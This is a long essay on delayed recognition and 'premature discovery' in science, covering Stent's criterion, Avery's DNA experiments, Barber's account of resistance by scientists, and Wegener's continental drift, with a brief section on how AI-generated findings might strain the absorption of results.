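# Premature discoveries and the lag before science absorbs new results

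## How a new result becomes part of science

Some correct scientific results go decades before other scientists believe them or build on them. The broadest name for this is delayed recognition. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, drew attention to it from 1970 onwards, according to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019). A sleeping beauty is a paper that gets very few citations for many years and then, fairly suddenly, a great many.

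"Premature discovery" is a narrower term than "delayed recognition" because it includes an explanation for the delay. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning whatever specialists in the field generally accept at the time. A paper can therefore go unnoticed without being premature, perhaps because nobody opened the journal. Historians have to tell the two situations apart, and premature discovery is best treated as one kind of delayed recognition, as Cole suggested and *What's in a name* endorses.

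### Notice, acceptance and integration

Publication makes a result available, but three more things must happen before it becomes part of science. Other researchers must learn that it exists (notice), specialists must come to treat it as probably true (acceptance), and people other than the discoverer must use it in their own work and connect it to the rest of what they know (integration). Absorption is the whole process from publication to integration, and the absorption lag is the time it takes.

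A result can clear one stage and stall at the next. In an invented example, a chemist who studies rust finds that a cheap ceramic conducts electricity ten times better after a week in salt water. She publishes in a journal on ship corrosion, which battery researchers, who have the most to gain from the result, do not read. Four years later, a battery researcher hears her speak at a conference and tells his colleagues, who assume that salt on the surface carries the current and that the ceramic itself has not changed. The whole field now knows about the result, but almost nobody believes it. The doubts end only when two laboratories clean the salt off their samples, repeat the measurement and find the same increase.

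Still, no further work follows. No theory of how charge moves through ceramics allows for the effect, so nobody can tell which other materials to try, and textbooks give it a footnote. Nine years later a physicist works out a new theory in which the effect is an ordinary consequence, and within a year dozens of groups are running experiments that depend on it. More publicity would have shortened the first four years of the delay but not the last nine.

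Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, split a claim to a discovery into disclosure, when the discoverer releases it to the world, and validation, when other scientists judge its accuracy, quality and importance. In biology, a journal article discloses a discovery and begins its validation at the same time. Vale and Hyman would rather separate the two, with disclosure through a preprint (a manuscript posted publicly before peer review) and validation afterwards by the journal's referees and the wider field.

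Their scheme stops at roughly the point where a result has won acceptance. An older article, *When does Information become Knowledge?* (Wyatt, 1972), is more useful for the stage after that. It treats a published finding as mere information until a field can fit it, without too much difficulty, into ideas it already holds. Stent made a similar point when he explained that by a lack of appreciation he meant that people did not seem able to do much with a discovery, not that it had escaped attention or that they thought it unimportant.

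### Three famous waits

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants from 1856 to 1863 and attributed the regular patterns among their offspring to separate hereditary elements. He gave two lectures on the work in 1865 and published it in 1866. Botanists took it up only in 1900, when three of them came across his paper while working independently on plant hybrids (Vyskot and Siroky, 2022, *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*).

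In 1944 Oswald Avery, a microbiologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, reported with Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty that DNA could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into virulent ones. This implied that genes are made of DNA, when most biologists expected them to be made of protein. According to Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, the idea gained acceptance during the 1950s.

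Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. EBSCO's *Wegener Proposes the Theory of Continental Drift* dates his proposal to January 1912. According to USGS's *Alfred Lothar Wegener*, his book on the theory came out in 1915, leading geologists attacked it, and the theory was still not generally accepted when he died in 1930. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* reports that discoveries about rock magnetism and the ocean floor, beginning in the mid-1950s, eventually convinced most scientists.

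People often mention the three together, but on the usual telling they stalled at different points. Hardly anyone discussed Mendel's paper. Everyone in geology knew about Wegener's theory, and most of them thought it wrong. Avery's result was well known and had influential supporters early on, yet for years most geneticists carried on as before. (The usual telling of Mendel's case is open to doubt, since he posted copies of his paper to botanists across Europe.)

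The stages are also less tidy in real cases than in the invented example. A laboratory can integrate a result before its field accepts it. Wyatt notes that Avery's paper led the biochemist Erwin Chargaff to study nucleic acids, and Chargaff's measurements later helped to persuade others that DNA could carry hereditary information. Absorption also has no clear end point. Stent counted eight years for Avery, up to an experiment on viruses that Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published in 1952. Cobb holds that there was no single moment when scientists realised what genes were made of, and he points to an article in *Nature* that still allowed for protein genes in 1961. The length of an absorption lag therefore depends on which group of people the historian considers and which event the historian picks to end it.

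Citation counts give firmer dates, but they measure the use of a paper, and a result can spread without people citing its paper. Few people cite the source of a finding once it is in every textbook. By the late 1960s biologists took Avery's conclusion for granted, and Wyatt found that the 1944 paper was being cited only about seventeen times a year.

### Use in science and use in practice

The time science takes to absorb a finding is often confused with the time before the finding is used in a hospital, a factory or a farm. In medicine, the standard figure for the second delay is seventeen years from research to clinical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) looked for the evidence behind this figure and found 23 papers that quantified some lag in health research, but few of them measured the same thing. Some measured from a study's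 ethics approval to its publication, others from publication to an official treatment guideline, and others from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval as a drug. Only one measured the time until actual use in practice.

Three separate estimates each came to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process. Balas and Bohen reached theirs by adding up the results of several smaller studies, and one of the figures they added was a range of six to thirteen years. Allowing for that range, Morris and colleagues put the total at 17 to 23 years. The lag also varied widely around the average from one treatment to another. In newborn care, the chain of papers behind artificial surfactant, which helps immature lungs work, spanned 13 years, while the chain behind intravenous feeding spanned 21.

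A longer delay lowers the return on research spending. For British research on heart disease, a 17-year lag implies a return of about 9 per cent a year from the health gains alone. A ten-year lag would raise that to 13 per cent, and a 25-year lag would cut it to 6 per cent. Most causes of the delay have little to do with what scientists believe, such as grant rounds, ethics approval, three phases of clinical trials, a regulator's decision and the drafting of guidelines by a committee. Some of the delay is deliberate, to establish that a treatment is safe and works. The delay can also shrink when enough people want it to. During the pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how a vaccine might take 17 months or less instead of 17 years.

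A result can be valued by scientists long before it is used in practice, and a practice can also spread before there is scientific support for it. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports Contopoulos-Ioannidis's finding that only a quarter of highly regarded basic-science papers with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after twenty years. In the other direction, doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a preventive measure for 25 years without evidence that it helped, according to a study in the review by Morris and colleagues. Inventors may even be the first to use some sleeping beauties. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* examined whether, in medicine too, patents draw on a neglected paper before other scientists do. In the invented example, a firm could have been selling salt-soaked ceramic for years while physicists ignored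 it.

From here on, absorption means only the use of a result within science. Delays in practical application matter when they affect that use, as when a successful product leads researchers to look again at a paper they had passed over.

### Why results wait

There are four main explanations for why science is slow to absorb some new results. Stent's is that a result waits because nothing connects it to accepted knowledge, so even a specialist who believes it cannot build on it. The second is resistance, in which scientists reject a result because it threatens ideas they hold or comes from an outsider. Bernard Barber described this tendency in *Science* in 1961, and Lederberg (2004), in *resistance to scientific discovery*, gives details of his article. The third and simplest is obscurity, meaning that the right people never read the paper or never saw what was in it. The fourth is sensible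 caution, meaning that a field does well to ignore claims that conflict with most of what it knows, since most such claims are wrong.

These explanations compete in any particular case, but someone who defends one can accept that the others apply elsewhere. Some can also be combined. Stent thought that Avery's result lacked a connection to accepted knowledge, and that scientists were right to leave such results alone. One can accept his explanation for the delay and still think the delay was a mistake. Scientists, historians and philosophers responded to Stent's position in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, edited by Ernest Hook.

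The most useful difference between the explanations is how they predict the wait will end. If a connection was missing, the wait should end soon after somebody discovers the missing piece, for old and young scientists alike. If scientists resisted the result, the wait should end slowly, as new scientists replace the opponents. The extreme version is Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, which holds that new ideas win because their opponents die and that persuasion has little to do with it. If the paper was obscure, the wait should end when someone happens to find it, with no new evidence needed. If scientists were being cautious, the wait should end when the evidence becomes strong enough, and many other claims should have waited in the same way and deserved to.

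That last prediction is hard to check from the famous cases. Mendel, Avery and Wegener are famous because they turned out to be largely right, whereas people rarely remember ignored claims that were false. We can therefore learn very little from the famous cases about how often scientists are wrong to ignore a claim.

### When findings arrive faster

If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to produce sound findings many times faster than people do, each finding would still have to pass through notice, acceptance and integration. If those stages continue at their current speed, absorption could become a serial bottleneck, a step that must finish before the next can start and so limits the speed of the whole chain. Whether this happens depends a good deal on which explanation of the historical delays is right.

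If results mostly wait because nobody reads them, software that reads everything could remove much of the delay. If they wait for a missing connection, the effect of AI depends on whether it is as good at supplying connections as it is at supplying results. If they wait because human specialists are unwilling to believe them, whether from resistance or caution, a larger supply of claims might make things worse, because more claims would compete for the attention of the same few people. Wyatt had a similar worry in 1972. He saw no reason to think that the indexes and abstracting services of his day would have improved the reception of Avery's paper, and he added that it might have fared worse among so many more papers.

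An AI system could also take up a result, test it and build on it even if no human specialist had formed an opinion of it. It is not obvious whether this should count as integration into science or as a separate process alongside it.

The mathematical proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 make a good test because, in mathematics, acceptance can be separated from the other two stages. In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A proof that passes gives mathematicians very strong grounds to accept that the theorem, as written in that language, is true, even if none of them has read the argument. They may still not have heard of the theorem or have any use for it.

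## Stent's explanation and the case of Avery's DNA work

Stent developed the idea of prematurity in response to a letter. In 1966 he published a short history of molecular genetics that mentioned neither Avery nor the experiments on pneumonia bacteria, and a microbiologist wrote to protest that the whole subject rested on Avery's proof. Stent agreed that he should have mentioned the proof but denied that the subject rested on it. Geneticists had known about the proof and did not distrust it, but for years they had done almost nothing with it. Stent explained this neglect by calling the proof "premature."

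### A criterion that leaves out impact

Stent raised an objection to his own term. If "premature" only means that nobody took up a discovery, it cannot explain why nobody did. He needed a criterion that people could apply without knowing what happened next. His criterion allows this, because in principle someone could check on the day of publication whether a series of steps connects the result to textbook knowledge. The explanation could then turn out to be wrong, since a result might lack such a connection and still spread quickly.

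Stent thought his criterion applied to present claims as well as past ones. He used it on two from his own day, extrasensory perception and the transfer of memories between animals by injecting tissue extracts. He wrote that the memory claim was premature whether or not it was true. Few neurophysiologists had bothered to check the experiments, and he thought this reasonable, because even a confirmed result would have given them nothing to work with. The criterion therefore predicts how specialists will respond to a claim, not whether the claim is true. Lists of premature discoveries include only those claims that were unconnected to accepted knowledge when they were made and later turned out to be true.

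Stent based his criterion on a theory of the mind taken from structuralism, a movement then influential in psychology and linguistics. According to this theory, the mind converts what the senses deliver into patterns, step by step, and never receives the raw data. Each step discards information that does not belong to the pattern. The data become meaningful only when they match a stronger pattern already in the mind. Stent cited research on vision in mammals as evidence that brains work this way. He argued that canonical knowledge is the stronger pattern for a scientist, so data that nobody can convert to fit it stay meaningless until somebody shows how to convert them.

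Stent's criterion does not depend on his comparison with the visual system. The visual system discards information it cannot use, but a journal article remains available, so a scientist who can make nothing of it now can return to it years later. "Meaningless" is also a strong word for Avery's result, which his contemporaries understood rather well.

### From dead bacteria to DNA

The bacteria that cause pneumonia come in several types, which differ in the sugar capsule around each cell. Cells with a capsule grow into smooth colonies and can kill a mouse, while cells that have lost it grow into rough colonies and are fairly harmless. In 1928 the English pathologist Fred Griffith injected mice with living rough bacteria of one type and heat-killed smooth bacteria of another. The mice died, and Griffith recovered living smooth bacteria of the heat-killed type from them. In the version Greenspan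 (2024) describes in *Historical Highlight*, type II rough bacteria had become type III smooth bacteria.

Griffith supposed that the living cells had fed on material from the dead ones. Avery had spent years helping to establish that the types bred true, and for months he did not believe the result. His colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute then reproduced it, first in mice and later in a test tube, and by 1932 one of them could transform bacteria with a cell-free extract. Adding alcohol to this extract produced a thick syrup of sugars, fats, proteins and two kinds of nucleic acid, and Avery had to find out which ingredient caused the transformation.

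Bearn (1985), in *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty*, describes the tests behind Avery, MacLeod and McCarty's 1944 conclusion that the substance transforming bacteria was DNA. The purified substance barely reacted with antibodies against the original bacteria, so it was not the sugar capsule. A standard chemical test for protein was negative, and one for DNA was strongly positive. No pure DNA-digesting enzyme existed yet, but the enzyme preparations that stopped transformation were the same ones that could break down known samples of DNA. Only 0.003 micrograms of the substance, diluted to one part in 600 million, was enough to transform bacteria. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, adds that protein-digesting enzymes had no effect on the substance, and that its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those calculated for DNA.

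The potency made a trace impurity seem an unlikely cause but did not rule one out. As Stegenga points out, the chemical tests could miss up to 5 per cent protein. If even one part in ten thousand of that 0.003 micrograms had been protein of ordinary size, the dose would have contained three or four million protein molecules. Alfred Mirsky, a Rockefeller colleague and an authority on the chemistry of the cell nucleus, pressed this objection for years, in print and in conversation. McCarty and Avery answered in 1946 with a purified DNA-digesting enzyme, which quickly destroyed the transforming activity. They had to use 100,000 times as much of the enzyme to detect any effect on protein.

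Avery was cautious in print about what the work meant. He and his co-authors wrote that, if others confirmed it, nucleic acids must have "biological specificity the chemical basis of which is as yet undetermined". They listed four possible interpretations of transformation, including a virus and an induced mutation, without choosing between them. Avery had been a little bolder in a May 1943 letter to his brother, where he wrote that it sounded like a virus but might be a gene.

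### A molecule that looked too simple

The obstacle was "specificity". DNA contains four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, which differ in their base (adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine). Phoebus Levene, another Rockefeller chemist, had proposed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that the four occur in equal amounts and in a fixed order. At first chemists took the whole molecule to be a single set of four, with a molecular weight of little more than 1,000. By the 1940s they knew that the weight ran into the millions, but many still pictured the same set of four repeated many times.

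Genes have to differ from one another in a vast number of ways, but biologists thought that DNA repeated one group of four units, which left nothing that could vary from gene to gene. Proteins vary enormously and are also found in chromosomes, so they concluded that genes were made of protein and that DNA had some supporting role in the structure. Stent thought this belief cut Avery's result off from canonical knowledge.

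Glass (1974) reports in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* that the cell biologist E. B. Wilson suggested in 1895 that inheritance might consist in passing a particular chemical compound from parent to offspring. He meant nuclein, now called nucleic acid, which Friedrich Miescher had found in cell nuclei in 1869. By 1925 Wilson had given up the idea because nucleic acids seemed remarkably uniform. "Premature" is a slightly misleading word for Avery's case, because biologists had made a rough connection between DNA and heredity in the 1890s and lost it when they came to believe, wrongly, that DNA was uniform.

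Stent took his evidence that geneticists could not use Avery's result from the essays of a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics. Glass counted 26 essays. Only Mirsky's made more than a passing reference to Avery, and he doubted that the transforming substance was pure DNA. Lederberg mentioned the work briefly. George Beadle gave it two favorable sentences, predicting that it had opened one of the most exciting chapters in genetics. Hermann Muller, who wrote on the nature of the gene, mentioned neither Avery nor DNA.

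The most telling example is Muller, the leading thinker on the gene, who left Avery's experiment out of a 1950 essay on the nature of the gene even though he knew the work well. Wyatt found that Muller had devoted about 3 per cent of a 1945 Royal Society lecture on the gene to nucleic acids, including a summary of Avery's findings. In 1947 Muller suggested in print that the transformed bacteria had taken up fragments of chromosome.

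By then the tetranucleotide hypothesis was breaking down. Erwin Chargaff, at Columbia University, measured the four bases in DNA from different species and found that their proportions were constant within a species but differed between species. Adenine roughly equalled thymine, and guanine roughly equalled cytosine, but the ratio of adenine and thymine to guanine and cytosine varied. A fixed repeat containing one of each base could not produce those figures. The order of the bases might therefore vary too, and a variable order could carry information.

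In 1952 Hershey and Chase, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York State, studied a virus that infects bacteria and consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. They labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the viruses attach to bacteria, and used a blender to shear off whatever remained on the outside. Stent reports that at least 80 per cent of the viral DNA entered the cells and at least 80 per cent of the protein stayed outside. Wyatt reports that about 75 per cent of the DNA and 20 per cent of the protein could not be removed from the infected bacteria. Less than 1 per cent of the parent viruses' protein turned up in the next generation. The experiment could not have detected proteins without sulphur.

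The Hershey–Chase experiment, which in Stent's account settled the question of DNA's role in heredity, was far less clean than Avery's. A fifth of the protein stayed with the cells, whereas Avery's critics had worried about contamination of 5 per cent or less. Cobb notes that in 1953 Hershey still argued that DNA was probably not the only determinant of heredity.

The best evidence for Stent's explanation is that a messier experiment won geneticists over, which should not have happened if they had only been waiting for cleaner proof. Their change of mind makes better sense if their background beliefs had changed in the meantime, so that DNA now looked capable of carrying genetic information. But defenders of scientific caution can reply, following Stegenga, that two unrelated methods pointing to the same conclusion are better evidence than either alone, even if one of them is sloppy. There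 was also a good deal of other support by 1952. Researchers had transformed other traits and other species, and Lederberg and Edward Tatum had shown in 1946 that bacteria exchange genes, when many biologists had doubted that bacteria had genes at all.

The effect of the 1952 experiment may also have been less "immediate and dramatic" than Stent remembered. That spring James Watson read long extracts from Hershey's letter about it to more than 400 microbiologists in Oxford. By his own account, almost none of them seemed interested. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid, according to a survey that Stegenga reports.

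### Noticing a result and building on it

Several people who had worked through the 1940s, and some later historians, thought Stent's story was false. Joshua Lederberg was the most persistent. As a medical student in 1945, he spent an evening reading Avery's paper and described the "excruciating pleasure" of it in his diary; The Scientist's *Unlimited in its Implications* prints the entry. He wrote a *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* and sent it to *Scientific American*, which did not publish it. In the covering letter, Lederberg (1973) complained that Stent would have skilfully misled a great many readers.

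Earlier, in a reply to Wyatt in *Nature*, Lederberg (1972) had argued that the work was too famous to need a footnote. Stegenga quotes him as saying that he taught from the 1944 paper throughout his time at Wisconsin, and that people often cited the discovery by Avery's name alone. The historian Robert Olby pointed out that Salvador Luria, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Macfarlane Burnet, all major figures, had visited Avery during the 1940s. Pirie (1972) wrote in *Avery in Retrospect* that the references Lederberg and Olby had gathered were enough to show that many biologists quickly recognised the significance of the work. Ute Deichmann argued in 2004 that the citations, more than 300 by 1954, showed that scientists in different disciplines appreciated the work immediately, and Cobb writes that scores of researchers soon embraced the idea that genes are made of DNA.

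Wyatt found that Avery's paper was hard for a geneticist to come across. British libraries held 36 copies of the *Journal of Experimental Medicine*, at least 20 of them in medical or veterinary collections, and McCarty's own abstract of the paper did not make clear its importance for genetics. Yet Wyatt found that the news travelled quickly by word of mouth, and he concluded that by 1952 a small number of influential people had accepted that DNA might carry genetic information.

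Most of this evidence does not count against Stent's explanation, because a diary entry or a citation does not show that geneticists could do anything with the result. Citations are especially weak evidence because, as Stegenga found, many of the early ones came from people who had worked on transformation, and the others tended to be vague about what the experiment had shown. When the Royal Society gave Avery its Copley Medal in 1945, it cited his chemical work on immunity and did not mention DNA.

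The critics' stronger argument is that several scientists changed their research because of Avery. Chargaff switched his laboratory from fat-protein compounds to nucleic acids, according to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*. Lederberg tried and failed to transform a bread mould, then investigated whether bacteria had a genetics at all, which led to his discovery with Tatum. Rollin Hotchkiss, at the Rockefeller, used DNA to pass penicillin resistance from one strain to another. André Boivin, in France, reported transformation in a different species, and in 1947 told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that every gene was probably a particular DNA molecule.

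Hershey belongs on this list too. Glass says Hershey and Chase ran their experiment because the work on transformation had made their question urgent. Cobb agrees that Hershey had followed Avery's research closely, and adds that in 1950 and 1951 several of Hershey's colleagues wondered whether the virus acted like a syringe, injecting DNA into the cell as a transforming principle.

Stent credits Chargaff and Hershey with making Avery's conclusion connectable, but both were already following it up, because they thought it worth pursuing, while it was by his criterion still unconnected. This is awkward for his explanation, since if the result had been a dead end for everyone, nobody would have done the work that supplied the missing connection.

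Stent's explanation still holds in a narrower form, for most geneticists. They bred flies and other higher organisms and could not use transformation in their experiments. Few of them knew any biochemistry, so they also could not judge the argument over protein contamination. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, says that most of those who had heard of Avery's claim neither accepted nor rejected it and carried on as before.

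Max Delbrück and his circle, who studied the viruses of bacteria, learned of Avery's result early but did nothing with it. Delbrück and Avery's brother were both at Vanderbilt University, and Delbrück read Avery's letter to his brother on the day it arrived. Luria heard the story from Avery himself at about the same time. Years later, in remarks that Bearn quotes, Delbrück explained that the discovery had not struck him as fundamentally new, because it only meant that some other large molecule carried the genes instead of protein. He wanted to understand how genes reproduce and hoped to do so without chemistry. He therefore set the result aside because of his choice of research programme, not because a logical step was missing.

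Nor was it true that nobody mistrusted the result. Glass was at the Cold Spring Harbor symposium of 1946, where McCarty presented the follow-up work, and he remembered intense interest along with a general feeling that judgement should wait. The sample might still contain protein, people said, and the transfer of a single protein gene would be enough to explain the effect. Some of the delay that Stent put down to integration was therefore a delay in acceptance. (Glass was not neutral. In his summary of a 1951 conference he had already written that the transforming agent was in all likelihood DNA, and akin to the genes if not identical with them.)

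### What counts as a simple logical step

Stent's criterion depends on the words "simple" and "logical", but he offers no test for either. A biologist in 1944 could have reasoned as follows. The transforming substance is DNA. It gives a bacterium a new trait, and the bacterium's descendants inherit the trait and keep making the substance. Anything that does this is a gene or something very like one. So at least one gene, in at least one bacterium, is made of DNA.

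This chain of reasoning is short, and people followed it at the time. The geneticist Sewall Wright wrote in a 1945 review that the results looked like the isolation and transfer of a gene. The next step was the problem, because DNA was thought to be the same everywhere, and a uniform substance cannot specify anything. The implications of the result did connect with canonical knowledge, but they contradicted it.

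Stent's phrase "cannot be connected" covers two different situations. In one, nobody can draw any inference from the result to what the field knows, as was arguably true of memory transfer. In the other, the result contradicts accepted knowledge, so scientists know what is at stake and have to decide whether to give up the result or the accepted belief. Mirsky gave up the result and concluded that the samples must contain protein, while Chargaff suspected the accepted belief and set out to test it. According to Bearn, Muller inferred that the extract contained genes partly because Mirsky had convinced him that it still contained protein.

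Two judges in 1944 could both have said that Avery's result clashed with the prevailing picture of DNA, so on that point Stent's criterion works without hindsight, as he hoped. They would probably have disagreed about whether the clash made the result premature. One might have treated the tetranucleotide hypothesis as settled chemistry, and the other as a guess about structure that Avery had just given people a reason to doubt, which is close to how Avery put it in his own hedged sentence. The criterion cannot settle whether a result is premature until somebody decides how firmly the field holds the belief in question, and the scientists themselves disagreed about that. Even the existence of genes in bacteria was open to dispute until 1946.

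Griffith's 1928 result is a useful test of Stent's criterion because it also went against accepted knowledge. Bacteriologists believed that the types were fixed and did not think of bacteria as having genes, and Griffith's own explanation was wrong. By Stent's criterion the result should have stalled, yet a Berlin laboratory repeated it the same year, and Avery's group worked on it, with interruptions, for more than a decade. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, argues that it moved forward because each next experiment was technically possible. Geneticists and other microbiologists, however, failed to explore it before the Second World War. Lederberg thought this more remarkable than anything that happened to Avery's paper, and he judged that the decisive experiments with other traits had been feasible twenty years before anyone tried them.

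### What later writers did with the concept

Glass accepted Stent's criterion but rejected his main example. He thought that eight years was quick for a small field recovering from a war, given that it had to replace one theory of the gene's chemistry with another. In his view, the real obstacle was that one trait in one species of bacterium did not show what genes are made of in peas or people, and geneticists changed their minds as the evidence broadened. Glass added that if Griffith had identified his substance as DNA in 1928, that would undoubtedly have been a premature discovery.

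He thought three older cases, those of Mendel, Miescher and Archibald Garrod, fitted the criterion better. Miescher's nuclein waited about 75 years for full appreciation. Garrod, a distinguished British physician, showed early in the twentieth century that certain inherited disorders arise when the body lacks a particular enzyme and a chemical reaction is blocked. His work was easy to find, since he published his lectures on the subject in 1909 and a second edition in 1923. Yet in 1942 J. B. S. Haldane, probably the best biochemist among the geneticists of the time, still cited Garrod only for examples of recessive inheritance. Beadle, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work on how genes control chemical reactions in bread mould, said in his Nobel lecture that he and his colleagues had rediscovered what Garrod had seen and added little that was new in principle. Their contribution was to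 show for many genes the link that Garrod had shown for a few.

It is hard to argue that Garrod's result lacked a connection to accepted knowledge, though, because other geneticists had been linking genes with enzymes since before 1908, if less explicitly. Glass himself partly blames the setting, since Garrod worked in a clinic and geneticists thought human heredity was impossible to study by experiment and not quite respectable. That seems to describe a low opinion of the source more than a missing logical connection.

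In 1975 Wyatt proposed widening the concept to include discoveries that no one could extend because of technical limits. His example was penicillin. Doctors did not take the idea of an antibiotic seriously until the sulphonamide drugs had shown that a chemical could cure infections, and Alexander Fleming, who persisted, could not purify his crude samples. No one thought the purification problem worth solving until the idea became acceptable. The example is a good one, but under the wider definition, calling a discovery premature does not show whether a missing theory, a missing technique or a missing reason to care held it up.

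Ernest Hook, who edited the 2002 volume on Stent's idea, tightened the wording. In his version, given in *Scientific Dissent*, a discovery is premature if logical steps cannot connect it to generally accepted knowledge "in a field". He had written about such a case for the 2002 volume. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi's group, which believed it had made elements heavier than uranium, might have split the nucleus. She was right, but physicists ignored her. Hook's chapter title attributes the episode to "interdisciplinary dissonance", and he thinks the initial scepticism was defensible.

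The added words, which specify a field, do the most to keep Avery's work as an example of prematurity. With them, the idea of DNA genes counts as premature in 1944 for people who bred flies but not for a biochemist with the equipment to measure bases. This claim doesn't require a theory of what minds can grasp. It also implies that the length of the wait depends on whether a result reaches the people who can use it. Avery was fortunate in this respect because Chargaff was across town at Columbia and had his own laboratory to redirect.

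## Resistance to new ideas and the case of continental drift

In Stent's account, geneticists ignored Avery's result because they could do little with it. The sociologist Bernard Barber was more interested in scientists who reject a claim because it threatens their beliefs or somebody's position. People had written at length about opposition to science from churches and governments, but Barber complained in his 1961 article, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", that nobody had looked as closely at opposition from scientists.

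### Barber's sources of resistance

Some of the sources of resistance Barber identified are beliefs. Scientists resist claims that contradict a theory they hold. In 1884 Svante Arrhenius argued in his doctoral thesis that salts split into charged particles in water. His examiners at Uppsala gave it a poor mark, since chemists knew that sodium reacts violently with water and couldn't see how it could exist there. Scientists also resist unfamiliar methods. When Karl Pearson applied statistics to heredity, the Royal Society asked him in 1900 to keep mathematics apart from biology in his papers, and he helped found the journal *Biometrika*, where he could combine them. Religious belief can also make scientists resist ideas, as it does other people. Leibniz attacked Newton's theory of gravity partly because he thought it harmful to religion.

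Other sources of resistance are social. A scientist's professional standing affects how others read the work. In 1886 a committee of the British Association rejected a paper as the work of a crank when its author's name had somehow come off, then found merit in it after learning that the physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it. Specialists also distrust outsiders, as Louis Pasteur found when doctors dismissed his views on germs because he was a chemist. Older scientists may resist the ideas of younger ones. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and was counting on younger ones.

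Barber also studied a case in which scientists' own assumptions delayed a discovery that nobody had attacked. I. B. Cohen praises this study, which Barber did with Renée Fox, in a review that Garfield (1992) printed in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*. Two medical researchers, Lewis Thomas and Aaron Kellner, had each injected rabbits with the enzyme papain and seen the animals' ears flop over. Both assumed that cartilage was inert and of little interest, and moved on to other work. Years later Thomas compared treated and untreated ears side by side and found that the enzyme had stripped material out of the cartilage.

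Anecdotes like these show that resistance happens but not how often. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, describe Barber's study as qualitative, and his examples, like the three famous delays, are ideas that were later accepted. They also report an early attempt at measurement, in which Cole found in 1970 that a paper's quality determines its reception, although the author's reputation affects whether people accept it. The Rayleigh story probably overstates how much reputation usually matters.

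Continental drift offers a better test, because a whole profession argued about it in print for decades and historians have gone through the arguments.

### Wegener's evidence

Most nineteenth-century geologists thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared it to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles into mountains. In his version, parts of the crust collapsed to form oceans, and continents could later sink while old sea floor became land. This explained why India, Africa and South America had similar fossils, since they had once been parts of a single continent, Gondwanaland, and the land between them had sunk. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* notes that geologists had been proposing vanished land bridges since Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist of the mid-nineteenth century.

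Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that three discoveries undermined the theory that the Earth was shrinking. Mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians showed that rock layers had been squeezed together by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could produce. Physicists found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, so it might not be cooling in the way people had assumed. Gravity measurements showed that mountains have a deficit of mass beneath them that balances the extra mass above. This balance, called isostasy, implies that continents float on denser material and so cannot sink to become ocean floor.

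Fossils seemed to show that the continents had once been connected, but gravity measurements seemed to show that no land between them could have disappeared. Wegener resolved this contradiction by proposing that the continents had moved sideways.

Wegener had several kinds of evidence for continental drift. The edges of Africa and South America fit together, better at the submerged edge of the continental shelf than at the shoreline. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum an ocean, are found only in southern Africa and South America, and fossils of the plant *Glossopteris* are found across the southern continents and in India. Rock formations also continued from one side to the other. For example, the folded mountains of the Cape resemble a range south of Buenos Aires. Wegener compared this to putting a torn newspaper back together by its edges and finding that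 the lines of print run straight across.

The evidence from ancient climates was closest to Wegener's field. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left scratched rock and debris in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, some of it now in the tropics. At the same time, swamps in Europe and North America laid down coal from plants that seem to have grown in a warm climate. If the continents had been where they are today, ice would have covered land near the equator while forests grew much further north. If the southern continents are put together near the South Pole, the glaciers form one ice cap and the coal swamps lie in the warm belt.

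Wegener also argued from the heights of the Earth's surface, which cluster around two levels, one slightly above the sea and another nearly five kilometres below it. If the ocean floors were sunken continents, one would expect the heights to spread around a single level. Two clusters suggest two different kinds of crust.

Not all of Wegener's evidence was this good. He believed that repeated measurements of longitude showed Greenland moving west at between about ten and nearly forty metres a year. Plates move 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so his rates were hundreds of times too high, and what he had taken for direct proof was measurement error.

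### The forces that were too weak

Wegener proposed two forces that might move the continents. One, the "flight from the poles", arises because the Earth spins and bulges at the equator. A floating continent's weight acts through its centre of mass, while the upward push of the material below acts through a lower point. The vertical points in a very slightly different direction at the two depths, so the weight and the upward push do not quite cancel, leaving a net force towards the equator. The other was the pull of the Moon and Sun, which he thought might drag the crust slowly westward and so account for the movement of the Americas.

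The two forces proposed to move the continents, flight from the poles and tidal forces, are real but tiny. The pole-flight force is roughly a millionth of a continent's weight. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and a leading critic of drift, calculated that tidal forces strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth's rotation within about a year.

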